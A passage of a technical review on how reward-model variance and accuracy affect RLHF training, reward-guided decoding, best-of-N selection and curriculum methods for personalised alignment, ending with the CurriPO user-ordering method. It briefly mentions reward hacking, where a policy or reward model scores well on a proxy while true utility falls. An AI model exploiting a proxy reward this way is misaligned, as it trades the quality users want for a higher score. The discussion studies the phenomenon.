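| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

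Training against a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly, but with small gaps between their scores, raised the true utility much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training against a learned reward model also raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on that score directly. The advantage did not last, because the true utility levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could then fall.

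Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the first-pass gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true utility. Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies correlated at −0.51 with the gain in true utility. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with that gain, at 0.94. The sample is small, and one of the six models was built to be accurate but have low variance, which helps explain why the correlation for accuracy was negative. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively related to progress.

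The other experiment combined several Pythia and Llama starting policies of up to about 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion. Which reward model produced the highest true utility depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest reward variance under every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. However, it was too inaccurate for this increase to produce the highest true utility.

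The table also shows the danger of estimating accuracy from stored examples. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on stored replies and the least accurate on replies the policy wrote.

### Rewards with the same best policy but different difficulty

Reinforcement learning researchers knew long before RLHF that two reward functions can have the same best policy and differ in how quickly a system learns from them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses of the form

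$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards, and $\Phi$ is any function that rates states, such as a robot's closeness to its goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve it in every environment. In small grid worlds, a well-chosen $\Phi$ greatly shortened learning, because the learner got credit for approaching the goal before it had ever arrived.

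Such bonuses add or subtract the same total for every complete reply to a given prompt, so they do not change the variance of reward across those replies. They help learners that assign credit step by step. Chloe's difficulty is different because her policy hardly ever produces a reply worth any credit. A bonus could help only if it distinguished partial steps the policy already takes towards playing the audience.

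Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which reward functions various kinds of feedback cannot distinguish, and when the differences between those functions affect the best policy. Accuracy also fails to distinguish many reward functions, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves accuracy. Such a transformation can still stretch or shrink the gaps between scores and so change their variance. With a KL penalty, it usually changes the best policy as well.

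Multiplying all of Chloe's scores by a large number may not solve the problem. A factor of 30 raises the variance 900-fold, but it also multiplies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of results. In the example above, rescaling would speed up the change in Chloe's warm replies as much as the change in the audience, whose logit would still move about 27 times more slowly.

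Other work has tried to raise the variance in less uniform ways. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few distinct values, such as right or wrong, and reports faster training and better performance. The noise doesn't change any reply's expected reward, so it adds no information about which reply is better. Any benefit must come from how the training algorithm handles its samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies the idea outside language models, to a learned cost function that penalises unsafe behaviour. Its loss function favours a wide spread of costs because a larger variance raises the upper limit on the gradient's size, though this doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

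*MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the opposite direction. For a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. *MMR1* uses this bound to choose which prompts the policy trains on, and leaves the reward model unchanged.

### Steering a language model while it writes

All of these results concern training, which changes the policy's parameters. Training a separate policy for every user is expensive, so a developer may instead leave the parameters alone and use the reward model during decoding, when the language model generates its reply. Decoding follows no gradient, so it doesn't matter that low variance flattens the training objective, but accuracy is still a poor guide for other reasons.

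Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward-guided decoding. At each step the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the decoder picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,f_u(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far and $\lambda$ sets the reward model's influence. Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which this combined score, added up over the whole reply, is higher for the reply that the user preferred. It tests the reward model in the form in which the decoder uses it.

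They first measured reward model accuracy and policy accuracy on TLDR, a set of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They compared how the two measures ranked the methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods and 0 when they agree on half. τ was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. Reward model accuracy was therefore little better than a coin toss for predicting which of two methods would have the higher policy accuracy.

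LoRe did well on both measures, with 82.6% for its reward model and about 81% for the steered policy. Most other methods did worse than no steering. With the largest language model, the unsteered policy ranked 64.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.7% under VPL, 60.3% under one reward model shared by all users and 49.7% under PReF. PReF's figure may understate how well the original method works, because Rezk and colleagues had to alter it to score single, unfinished replies instead of comparing two complete ones.

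On PRISM, the link was also weak, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. The shared reward model was more accurate than every personalised one, but its lead was smaller than in the main comparison. That comparison used only one test choice per user, and the shared model scored 77.9% and PReF 74.3%. On all of the test choices, they scored 64.5% and 62.7%.

### Does the output resemble what the user would write?

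A system that ranks two existing replies correctly may still be unable to write a good one. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark in which the users are researchers and the task is to write titles for their abstracts. In each comparison, the preferred option is the researcher's own title and the rejected option is the real title of a similar paper. The researcher's title is also the target for generated titles, which are scored with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words they share with it.

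| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B model | ROUGE-1, 3B model | ROUGE-1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| One shared reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

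The shared reward model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy but produce equally good titles. Their ROUGE scores are so close at every size that the decoder may well be picking nearly the same titles under both. Across all methods, neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE, and every correlation was slightly negative.

Pref-LaMP also shows that evaluating a reward model by its own scores can mislead. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare the titles it had steered with unsteered ones, the shared reward model scored the steered titles higher 99.9% of the time, but steering improved the 7B model's titles by just half a ROUGE point. GenARM, a reward model designed to score token by token, scored its steered titles higher 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly further from the researchers' titles than the unsteered ones.

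The last two rows of the table use no reward model. The developer puts some of the user's earlier choices into the prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new request, and the language model infers the pattern. This approach made the smallest model perform worse. With models of 3 billion parameters or more, it beat every reward-guided method, and Rezk and colleagues recommend it to practitioners over the published alternatives.

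Title writing suits this approach particularly well, however, because the examples include titles the researcher wrote, which show the model exactly what to produce. Chloe has never written a chatbot reply, so she can only supply replies she chose. If none of them plays a sceptical audience, her examples will not show the model what she wants. The comparisons in Pref-LaMP are also an imperfect test of personal taste. A reward model can often reject the wrong title because it fits the abstract less well, which may be why a reward model that knows nothing about the user reaches 85%.

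### A benchmark that claims to predict results

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized RewardBench* that a better accuracy test would predict a reward model's usefulness. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote a "chosen" answer that covers those points and a "rejected" answer that avoids them. Human raters gave both high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the rejected answers scored somewhat lower. On coverage of the user's points, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones below 1.5. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area.

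Ma and colleagues then used six reward models in two ways on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The first was best-of-N sampling, a decoding method in which the model wrote 16 complete replies and the reward model picked one. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Another language model scored the results against the users' lists.

The benchmark's ranking of the six reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-N ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, and its results do look better on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking, partly because the most accurate reward model also came first in both tests.

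Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion. A Spearman correlation among six items must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure rests on about a thousand comparisons per subject area, but this only shows that they measured those six models precisely. The least accurate of the six, at about 54%, came second in both tests. Leaving it out raises the correlation with PPO from 0.37 to 0.9.

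The PPO results also varied widely. Two of the reward models left the policy worse than before training, and another raised the policy's score from 0.15 to 0.36 in one subject area but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.02 in another. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so reward hacking may explain part of this. The six were also general reward models that received no information about the user, so their results show little about whether accuracy predicts usefulness for reward models fitted to individuals, where Rezk and colleagues found such a weak link.

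### Choosing among complete replies

Best-of-N sampling avoids two of the problems above because it scores only finished replies and uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores. Real per-user reward models are far from perfect, and *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) examines how they fail.

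Their policy already sees examples of the user's writing. It produces up to 30 candidates for tasks such as headlines, paper titles and product reviews, and a candidate's true utility is its ROUGE similarity to what the user wrote. If $\rho_u$ is the correlation between a reward model's scores and the true utilities, the chosen candidate's expected utility is roughly

$$\mu_u+\rho_u\,\sigma_u\,c\sqrt{\ln N},$$

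where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and spread of the candidates' true utilities, $N$ is their number and $c$ is a constant. When $\rho_u$ is zero, extra candidates add nothing, and when it is negative they do harm. A small $\sigma_u$ limits the gain even for a perfect reward model, because there is little to choose between the candidates.

Zhang and He identify two failures behind low correlations between reward scores and true utilities. The first is what they call user-level collapse, where a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything for a particular user. On product reviews, this happened to 25% of users when each had a separate reward model and to none when all shared one. It mainly affected users whose candidates differed little in true utility, which gave the reward model little to learn from. The second is query-level reward hacking, where the scores for a particular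 request are negatively correlated with the true utilities. On paper titles, this affected 37% of requests under separate reward models and 46% under the shared one, which performed no better than random choice.

Their remedy is to have each user's reward model predict both a score $\mu$ and its own uncertainty $\sigma^2$ for a candidate with true utility $y$, and to train it on the loss

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

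The reward model can raise $\sigma^2$ for noisy examples, which reduces their influence on $\mu$. A second term in the loss improves the ranking among good candidates. Averaged over five tasks, collapse fell from 15% of users to none, and hacking fell from 25% of requests to 6%. With 30 candidates, selection recovered between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect choice.

One result qualifies the advice to prefer examples over reward models. On the title-writing task from which Pref-LaMP derives, Zhang and He found that a reward model improved on a policy that already had the user's examples in its prompt. Their reward models scored complete titles, though, and learned from measured similarity to the user's text instead of pairwise choices. They also tested only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each dataset, so the result may not hold for users with six conversations.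 Examples in a prompt could not replace the trained reward model for choosing between candidates. On headlines, a language model with a description of the user picked the better of two candidates 49.9% of the time.

Selection can also only choose from the replies the policy writes. If the chatbot plays the audience in one of every 10,000 replies, 99.7% of batches of 30 candidates will contain nothing Chloe wants, however accurate her reward model is.

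## How curriculum methods choose what to train on next

Chloe's reward model would train the chatbot quickly if the chatbot already played a sceptical audience now and then. A curriculum is one way to get it to do so. The chatbot might first learn to reply with questions instead of advice, then to ask harder questions, and finally to ask them as a sceptical audience would. Each stage makes the next behaviour common enough for training to reinforce it.

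A curriculum designer makes four decisions: what to order, how to measure difficulty, when to move to the next stage, and what to keep from earlier ones. The designer can order training examples, prompts, tasks or reward functions, and can keep only the latest policy or also store past scores and older policies.

### Easy examples first

The simplest approach is to train on easy examples before hard ones, for which researchers usually cite *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009). People have mostly designed these orders by hand. An example that looks easy to the designer may be hard for the model, and a fixed order cannot adjust if training goes more slowly than expected.

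Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, measures difficulty by the learner's loss. It trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold, which it gradually raises. In an earlier example, the reward-model losses were 0.3 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 1.2 for Chloe. With a threshold of 0.6, self-paced learning would train on Ana and Ben and leave Chloe for later, whereas Meta Reward Modeling gives Chloe the largest weight straight away.

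### Goals within reach

In reinforcement learning, an item that is too hard may produce no reward. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to reach many positions. The reward was 1 if the robot reached its goal in time and 0 otherwise, so the robot learned nothing from goals it never reached.

After each round of training, one curriculum method measured how often the policy reached each recent goal, and favoured goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%. Goals with lower success rates gave too little reward to learn from, and the policy had already mastered those with higher rates. One neural network proposed new goals, while another learned to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones. Training also repeated some old goals so that the policy would not forget them. The exact choice of the 10% and 90%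 limits made little difference.

A success rate of $p$ gives a reward variance of $p(1-p)$, so keeping success rates between 10% and 90% keeps the variance at or above 0.09. This avoids the low variance that Razin and colleagues proved makes training slow.

Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on some goals will occasionally reach others close by. This is plausible for positions on a floor, but users' preferences may have gaps between them that no intermediate goal fills. Intermediate difficulty is also only a proxy for long-term improvement. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers use it because they expect short-term progress to add up. The survey also describes a way to find goals of intermediate difficulty without setting limits on the success rate. Several networks predict how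 well the policy will do on a goal, and their predictions tend to differ when the goal is neither too easy nor too hard.

### A scoring rule in full

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) orders the levels of computer games that generate a new level from each random seed. The method cannot control how the game builds a level, but it can return to levels the learner has already played. It favours those where the learner's predictions were most wrong.

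During training, the learner maintains a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the total future reward from state $s$. If step $t$ brings reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, the prediction error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A level's score after an episode of $T$ steps is

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big|\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Big|.$$

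The inner sum combines the errors from step $t$ onwards, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. Taking absolute values stops better-than-expected results at some steps from cancelling out worse-than-expected ones at others.

Suppose an episode is a single chatbot reply, with a reward of 1 for playing the audience and 0 otherwise. The score is then $|r-V|$. If the policy plays the audience with probability $p$ and the learner correctly predicts $V=p$, the average score is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the reward variance. It is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, 0.02 when $p$ is 99%, and 0.0002 when $p$ is 0.01%. Levels that are far too hard therefore score as low as those the policy has mastered. Jiang and colleagues expect the method to choose the hard levels later, once skills learned on other levels make success possible.

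The probability of replaying level $i$ combines its rank by score with the time since the policy last played it:

$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which the policy last played level $i$. In the main experiments, $\beta$ and $\rho$ were both 0.1, so the highest-scoring level received about 90% of replays until its score changed. The second term makes a level more likely to be replayed the longer it has gone unplayed. This matters because a level's score describes the policy at its last attempt, and a level that was too hard then may be learnable now. Performance improved only when the rule used both terms.

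This rule raised the average score on unseen levels by 28% compared with choosing levels at random, across 16 games with 200 training levels each. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. In mazes of known difficulty, the rule moved towards harder mazes as training went on, without access to the difficulty labels. In one set of mazes, however, no useful order emerged for about the first 4,000 updates.

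Prediction error can also be a poor guide when rewards are noisy, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes. Random rewards keep the error high however long training continues. The paper used prediction error to choose which past experiences to learn from again.

The rule also works when the supply of levels is unlimited. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes a buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the level least likely to be replayed, but only if the new level has a higher score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this way of choosing levels.

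### Keeping solutions as stepping stones

Prioritised level replay stores many levels but trains a single policy. POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced, keeps a separate agent for each environment. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) summarises its cycle in three steps:

1. Create new environments, favouring novel ones.
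2. Train each agent in its own environment.
3. Test every agent in every environment, and transfer those that do better than the current agent.

POET tests an agent in another environment in two ways. In a direct transfer, it tries the agent without further training. In a proposal transfer, it first trains the agent in the new environment for a while, which can find an agent that starts badly but learns quickly.

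If users took the place of environments, POET would keep training Chloe's policy and also try Ana's and Ben's policies under her reward model. Another user, Dev, might want the chatbot to quiz him on his slides. Starting from Dev's policy and training it for Chloe could work better than any amount of further training on her original policy.

Wang and colleagues found that transferring agents between environments was essential to POET's performance, and that it was hard to predict which solutions would be useful in other environments. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, agents that passed through other environments learned gaits they would not otherwise have found. The drawback is that testing 100 agents in each of 100 environments takes 10,000 tests.

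### Recent curricula for language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), classes curriculum learning as a form of exploration, alongside methods such as sampling replies more randomly. Three methods from 2026 choose what to train on while a language model learns several things at once.

**MRACL** orders prompts. Liu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MRACL*, scored replies from 0 to 10 on truthfulness, helpfulness, expression of uncertainty and instruction following. Before training, the model answers each of 15,000 prompts four times, and the average scores place the prompt at a point $R_i$ in a four-dimensional space. The mean of all these points, $\bar R$, serves as an estimate of the model's current ability. At step $t$ of $T$, a prompt's priority score is

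$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\|R_i-\bar R\|+\frac{t}{T}\,\frac{\|R_i-R_{\min}\|}{\cos^2\theta+0.5}-0.2\,E_i,$$

and prompts with lower values are more likely to be chosen. $R_{\min}$ is the point with the lowest possible scores, and $\theta$ measures how unevenly a prompt scores across the dimensions. $E_i$ is positive if the prompt's scores have just risen.

With two dimensions and an average of (5, 5), a prompt scoring (5, 4) gets a value of 1.0 at the start of training, while one scoring (1, 1) gets 5.7. By the end, if the scores and the average haven't changed, the values are 4.3 and 0.9, so the hard prompt has moved ahead. The postponement is mild, because before a bonus for rarely used prompts is added, the best-placed prompt is only about seven times as likely to be chosen as the worst-placed one.

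Liu, Huo and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model converged 1.62 times faster with MRACL than with DUMP, an earlier curriculum, and 2.55 times faster than with no curriculum. Preparing the initial scores took about two hours, compared with ten for training, so the saving in total time is smaller on a first run. After 100 steps, another language model chose MRACL's replies over the untrained model's 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DUMP, 57.4% without a curriculum and 56.9% for a fixed easy-to-hard order. The fixed order improved results quickly at first, but they declined as the prompts got harder. The researchers report no range across training runs for these win rates, so the smaller differences may be partly chance.

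**SPARD** changes the weights of reward dimensions and categories of prompts. Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, used eight reward dimensions, including correctness and fluency, and four categories, such as code and creative writing. For each dimension $i$, they track the running mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ of its scores. $Q_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i-0.1\,\sigma_i$, so a gain counts for less if the scores have also become more erratic. The new weight is then

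$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,e^{3Q_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{3Q_j}}.$$

If two dimensions start with equal weight and only one gains 0.2, the weight of the one that gained rises to 65%, and to 95% after five such updates. A dimension on which the model makes no progress therefore loses weight, whether the model has mastered it or cannot yet improve on it.

SPARD also gives more weight to categories where the scores of the model's replies vary widely on the dimensions that currently matter most. This resembles choosing prompts with high reward variance.

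SPARD averaged 50.0 across seven benchmarks with one model and 63.7 with another, compared with 48.5 and 62.2 for equal, fixed weights. Zhi and colleagues intend the weights to follow current progress, but each update multiplies the old weight, so past gains accumulate. With an update at every training step, a dimension that improved early and then stalled would keep its larger weight until the others caught up.

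**PAC** divides training among tasks. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, observe that some earlier curricula favour tasks that cause large updates, even if those updates do not raise the reward. They train with group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and standardises their rewards. The result, called an advantage, is how many standard deviations a reply's reward is above or below the group's mean. PAC's estimate of a task's usefulness is

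$$u_i=(1+s_i)\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the average size of the task's recent advantages and $s_i$ is the slope of its recent rewards, divided by the total size of all the tasks' slopes.

The slope can distinguish users whose advantages are the same. Suppose a group of eight replies is half warm and half blunt. Ben's reward model scores the warm replies 0.8 and the blunt ones 0.2, while Chloe's scores them 0.11 and 0.10. After standardisation, the advantages are about +1 and −1 for both users, so a curriculum based only on advantages would treat them alike. If Ben's rewards then rise steadily and Chloe's hardly change, PAC gives Ben a usefulness of nearly 2 and Chloe about 1. PAC treats these figures as uncertain and chooses tasks partly at random, so it still tries tasks with little evidence.

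Yu and colleagues tested PAC on puzzles, mathematics and code with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. It reached the final score of the strongest competing curriculum in 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer steps, and its final average was higher in all four comparisons. The smallest model averaged 0.302 with PAC against 0.267 with the competitor. The largest averaged 0.600 against 0.589, a gap no bigger than the variation between runs. All the rewards came from automatic checks of correctness, and Yu and colleagues warn that the slope may be unreliable with noisier reward models. Training a separate model on each task gave a higher average than PAC in every comparison but required one training run per task.

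### None of these methods orders users

| Method | What it orders | What gives an item priority | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | Examples or prompts | A difficulty rating made in advance | One |
| Self-paced learning | Examples | Loss below a rising threshold | One |
| Goal generation | Goals | Intermediate success rate | One, which receives the goal as input |
| Prioritised level replay | Game levels | Large prediction errors or a long wait | One |
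| POET | Environments | Novelty | One per environment |
| MRACL | Prompts | Scores near the average at first, low scores later | One |
| SPARD | Reward dimensions and prompt categories | Gains in score and widely spread scores | One |
| PAC | Tasks | Large advantages and rising rewards | One |

MRACL comes closest to personalisation. Liu, Huo and colleagues also trained a model with helpfulness weighted four times as heavily as truthfulness, much as PReF describes a user by weights on shared factors. Those weights affect the reward but do not appear in the priority formula, so two users whose prompts had the same scores would get the same order of prompts even if they valued different things.

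Replacing PAC's tasks with users would create another problem. A single model can learn both algebra and logic puzzles, but when Ana and Ben prefer different replies to the same message, it cannot learn both replies unless it also receives the user's identity. The alternative is to save separate policies, as POET does. CurriPO also saves separate policies. To choose which user to train for next, it sets aside those whom every saved policy serves too badly and picks the worst-served of the rest.

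### Postponing hard cases or giving them more weight

Other methods do the opposite and give hard cases more weight immediately. Zhi and colleagues cite DRBO and MDO, which prioritise the reward dimensions with the lowest scores. Yu and colleagues cite *Hard Tasks First* (2024), which prioritises difficult tasks. Whether this helps Chloe depends on why she is a hard case.

If the obstacle to learning a user's preferences is missing data, each of her few comparisons still supplies a usable gradient, which is larger when the model predicts her choice badly. Giving her comparisons more weight can therefore help immediately, as it did when Zhao and colleagues reweighted minority users. Self-paced learning would give them less weight, because it favors examples with low losses and users with unusual tastes have high ones. However, more weight cannot supply information that her comparisons lack,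 and too much will fit the model to their noise.

If Chloe's reward model is accurate but the starting policy plays the audience only once in 10,000 replies, raising her share from 1,000 samples to 10,000 would produce just one example of that behavior on average. A starting policy that plays the audience in a tenth of its replies would produce 100 examples from the original 1,000 samples. Multiplying her gradient instead would mostly speed up the shift from blunt to warm replies. It makes more sense to postpone her training until a policy trained for another user provides a better starting point.

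Some experiments support postponing difficult examples in policy training. When Liu, Huo and colleagues reversed MRACL's schedule so that low-scoring prompts came early, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse. Kim and Choi found that CurriPO performed substantially worse without its minimum threshold. Neither experiment varied the cause of the difficulty, so the advice to match the treatment to the cause rests mainly on how the gradients behave.

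Giving a user more weight can still help in policy training if the policy sometimes succeeds for that user but has had too little training on their messages. A user who rarely sends messages, but whose preferred reply appears in 5% of samples, may need only a larger share of the training. A developer could also use both treatments in sequence, giving Chloe's comparisons more weight while fitting her reward model, then postponing training a policy against it.

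Giving extra weight to a user whom no policy can satisfy wastes training that could help others, while postponing them does little harm. But postponement can also leave a satisfiable user waiting indefinitely. Chloe wants the model to play the audience. If everyone else wants either warm or blunt replies, no policy trained for them will start doing that, so training may never reach Chloe.

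## How CurriPO orders users and trains policies for them

CurriPO, which Kim and Choi introduced in August 2026, uses a sequence of users as its curriculum. It trains a policy for one user at a time and saves every policy. Before each new stage, it measures how well the saved policies suit all the users, then starts the next user's training from the policy that suits that user best.

Other curricula need a person or a program to supply tasks of the right difficulty. Kim and Choi claim that a sufficiently diverse population makes this unnecessary, because users whose reward models are easy to optimise are stepping stones to users with harder ones. They have tested the claim only on simulated robots, so CurriPO scores short clips of movement.

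### Scoring every policy for every user

CurriPO starts with a pool of recorded clips, $\mathcal D$, and a reward model $f_u$ for each user, fitted to that user's choices between pairs of clips. It does not update the reward models afterwards.

Since raw scores from different reward models do not share a scale, CurriPO standardises each reward model over the pool for policy training:

$$\hat r_u(s,a)=\frac{f_u(s,a)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u},$$

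where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the user's scores on the recorded behaviour. Kim and Choi do this so that one KL weight $\beta$ can work for all users. Without it, a user whose scores were spread ten times as widely would in effect get a KL penalty a tenth as strong.

Standardising does not solve the problem of low reward variance. The pool includes both fast and slow movement, and a reward model whose scores have a spread of 1 across the pool can still give nearly constant scores to one policy's clips.

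CurriPO then runs each saved policy for a few episodes and scores the resulting clips under every user's reward model. One set of episodes per policy is enough for all users because they differ in their preferences but share the same robot and surroundings. Testing 100 policies for 100 users therefore takes 100 sets of episodes, whereas the POET method of Wang and colleagues would need 10,000 tests.

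CurriPO turns each clip's score into a percentile of the recorded behaviour. The average percentile of a policy's clips is what Kim and Choi call its competence for that user:

$$\mathrm{comp}(\pi,u)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal N_u(\bar f_u(\xi))\big],\qquad \mathcal N_u(x)=\Pr_{\xi\sim\mathcal D}\big[\bar f_u(\xi)\le x\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a clip and $\bar f_u(\xi)$ is its average score over time. Suppose the pool held five clips, which a user's reward model scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A new clip scoring 2.5 would have a percentile of 0.4, and one scoring 4.2 would have a percentile of 0.8. A policy that produced these two clips equally often would have a competence of 0.6. A policy whose clips resembled a random draw from a large pool would have a competence of about 0.5 for every user.

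Percentiles depend only on the order of the clips' scores, so the small score gaps that slow policy training do not make it harder to choose between saved policies.

### Choosing a user and a starting policy

After $k$ stages, CurriPO has a set $\mathcal W_k$ of saved policies, including the untrained starting policy $\pi_0$. A user's coverage is the highest competence that any of these policies has for that user:

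$$C_k(u)=\max_{\pi\in\mathcal W_k}\mathrm{comp}(\pi,u).$$

CurriPO admits only users whose coverage is at least a threshold $c_{\mathrm{lo}}$, which Kim and Choi set to 0.6. Among the admitted users it picks the one with the lowest coverage, $u_k$, and it starts that user's training from the saved policy $\pi_{w_k}$ with the highest competence for that user:

$$u_k=\arg\min_{u:\,C_k(u)\ge c_{\mathrm{lo}}}C_k(u),\qquad \pi_{w_k}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal W_k}\mathrm{comp}(\pi,u_k).$$

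If several policies tie, it uses the newest.

The threshold keeps CurriPO from training for users whom every saved policy serves badly. Among the admitted users, CurriPO picks the least covered, which avoids more training for those who are already well served. Kim and Choi borrow the idea of expanding gradually towards harder objectives from Florensa and colleagues' work on goal generation, but keep only the lower of its two limits on difficulty.

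Competence is only a rough guide to whether training will work, because it is an average, and Razin and colleagues tie the speed of training to reward variance. Two saved policies could both have a competence of 0.65 for the same user, even if one always moves in much the same way, with all its clips ranked near 0.65, and the other is erratic, with clips ranked anywhere from 0.3 to 1. CurriPO treats the two as tied, although the erratic policy gives training some excellent clips to reinforce. Florensa and colleagues could rely on an average because their rewards were 0 or 1, and the average of such rewards determines their variance. A developer could compute the variance for every user and policy from the probe episodes that CurriPO already runs.

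### Training and saving a policy

The new policy begins as a copy of $\pi_{w_k}$. CurriPO then trains it for a fixed number of steps towards

$$\pi_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\Big[\hat r_{u_k}(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{w_k}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

CurriPO uses the usual objective, except that it penalises distance from the policy that began the current stage rather than from the initial policy. According to Kim and Choi, the penalty preserves useful behaviour within a stage, while updating the reference between stages allows the policy to change substantially over several small steps.

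CurriPO saves $\pi_{k+1}$ alongside the older policies, probes it, and chooses again. Coverage is a maximum over this growing set of policies, so if a stage goes badly, its policy goes unused and nobody's measured coverage can fall, except through noise in the probes.

### Reuse, stopping and assignment

Kim and Choi allow a user more than one stage because a reward model that trains one starting policy slowly may train another quickly. CurriPO can reuse a user's reward model up to $q$ times, with $q=2$ in the experiments. The reward model becomes eligible for reuse when a newer policy has higher competence for that user than the policy from which the user's last stage began.

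This rule compares starting points, so the newer policy may have been trained for another user or produced by this user's own last stage. In the second case, reuse is just further training with the KL reference moved forward. The selection formula above does not include the reuse rule, so the rule must act as an additional filter on the admitted users.

The process stops when every user's coverage reaches $c_{\mathrm{stop}}$, which was 0.9 in the experiments, or when it has used up its budget of simulated steps. Each user then receives the saved policy that his or her own reward model prefers:

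$$\pi_u=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal W}\mathrm{comp}(\pi,u).$$

Here $\mathcal W$ is the final set of saved policies. The policy a user receives need not come from that user's own stage, and many users never have a stage. The experimental budget allowed at most 24 stages, so in a population of 100, at least 76 users received either the starting policy or one that CurriPO had trained for someone else.

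### A worked example

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Eve, Finn, Gita and Hugo want a simulated robot to run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, respectively. The starting policy barely moves. The threshold is 0.60, and the process stops once every user's coverage is at least 0.90. The last four columns give each policy's competence for each user.

| Policy | Trained for | Started from | Eve | Finn | Gita | Hugo |
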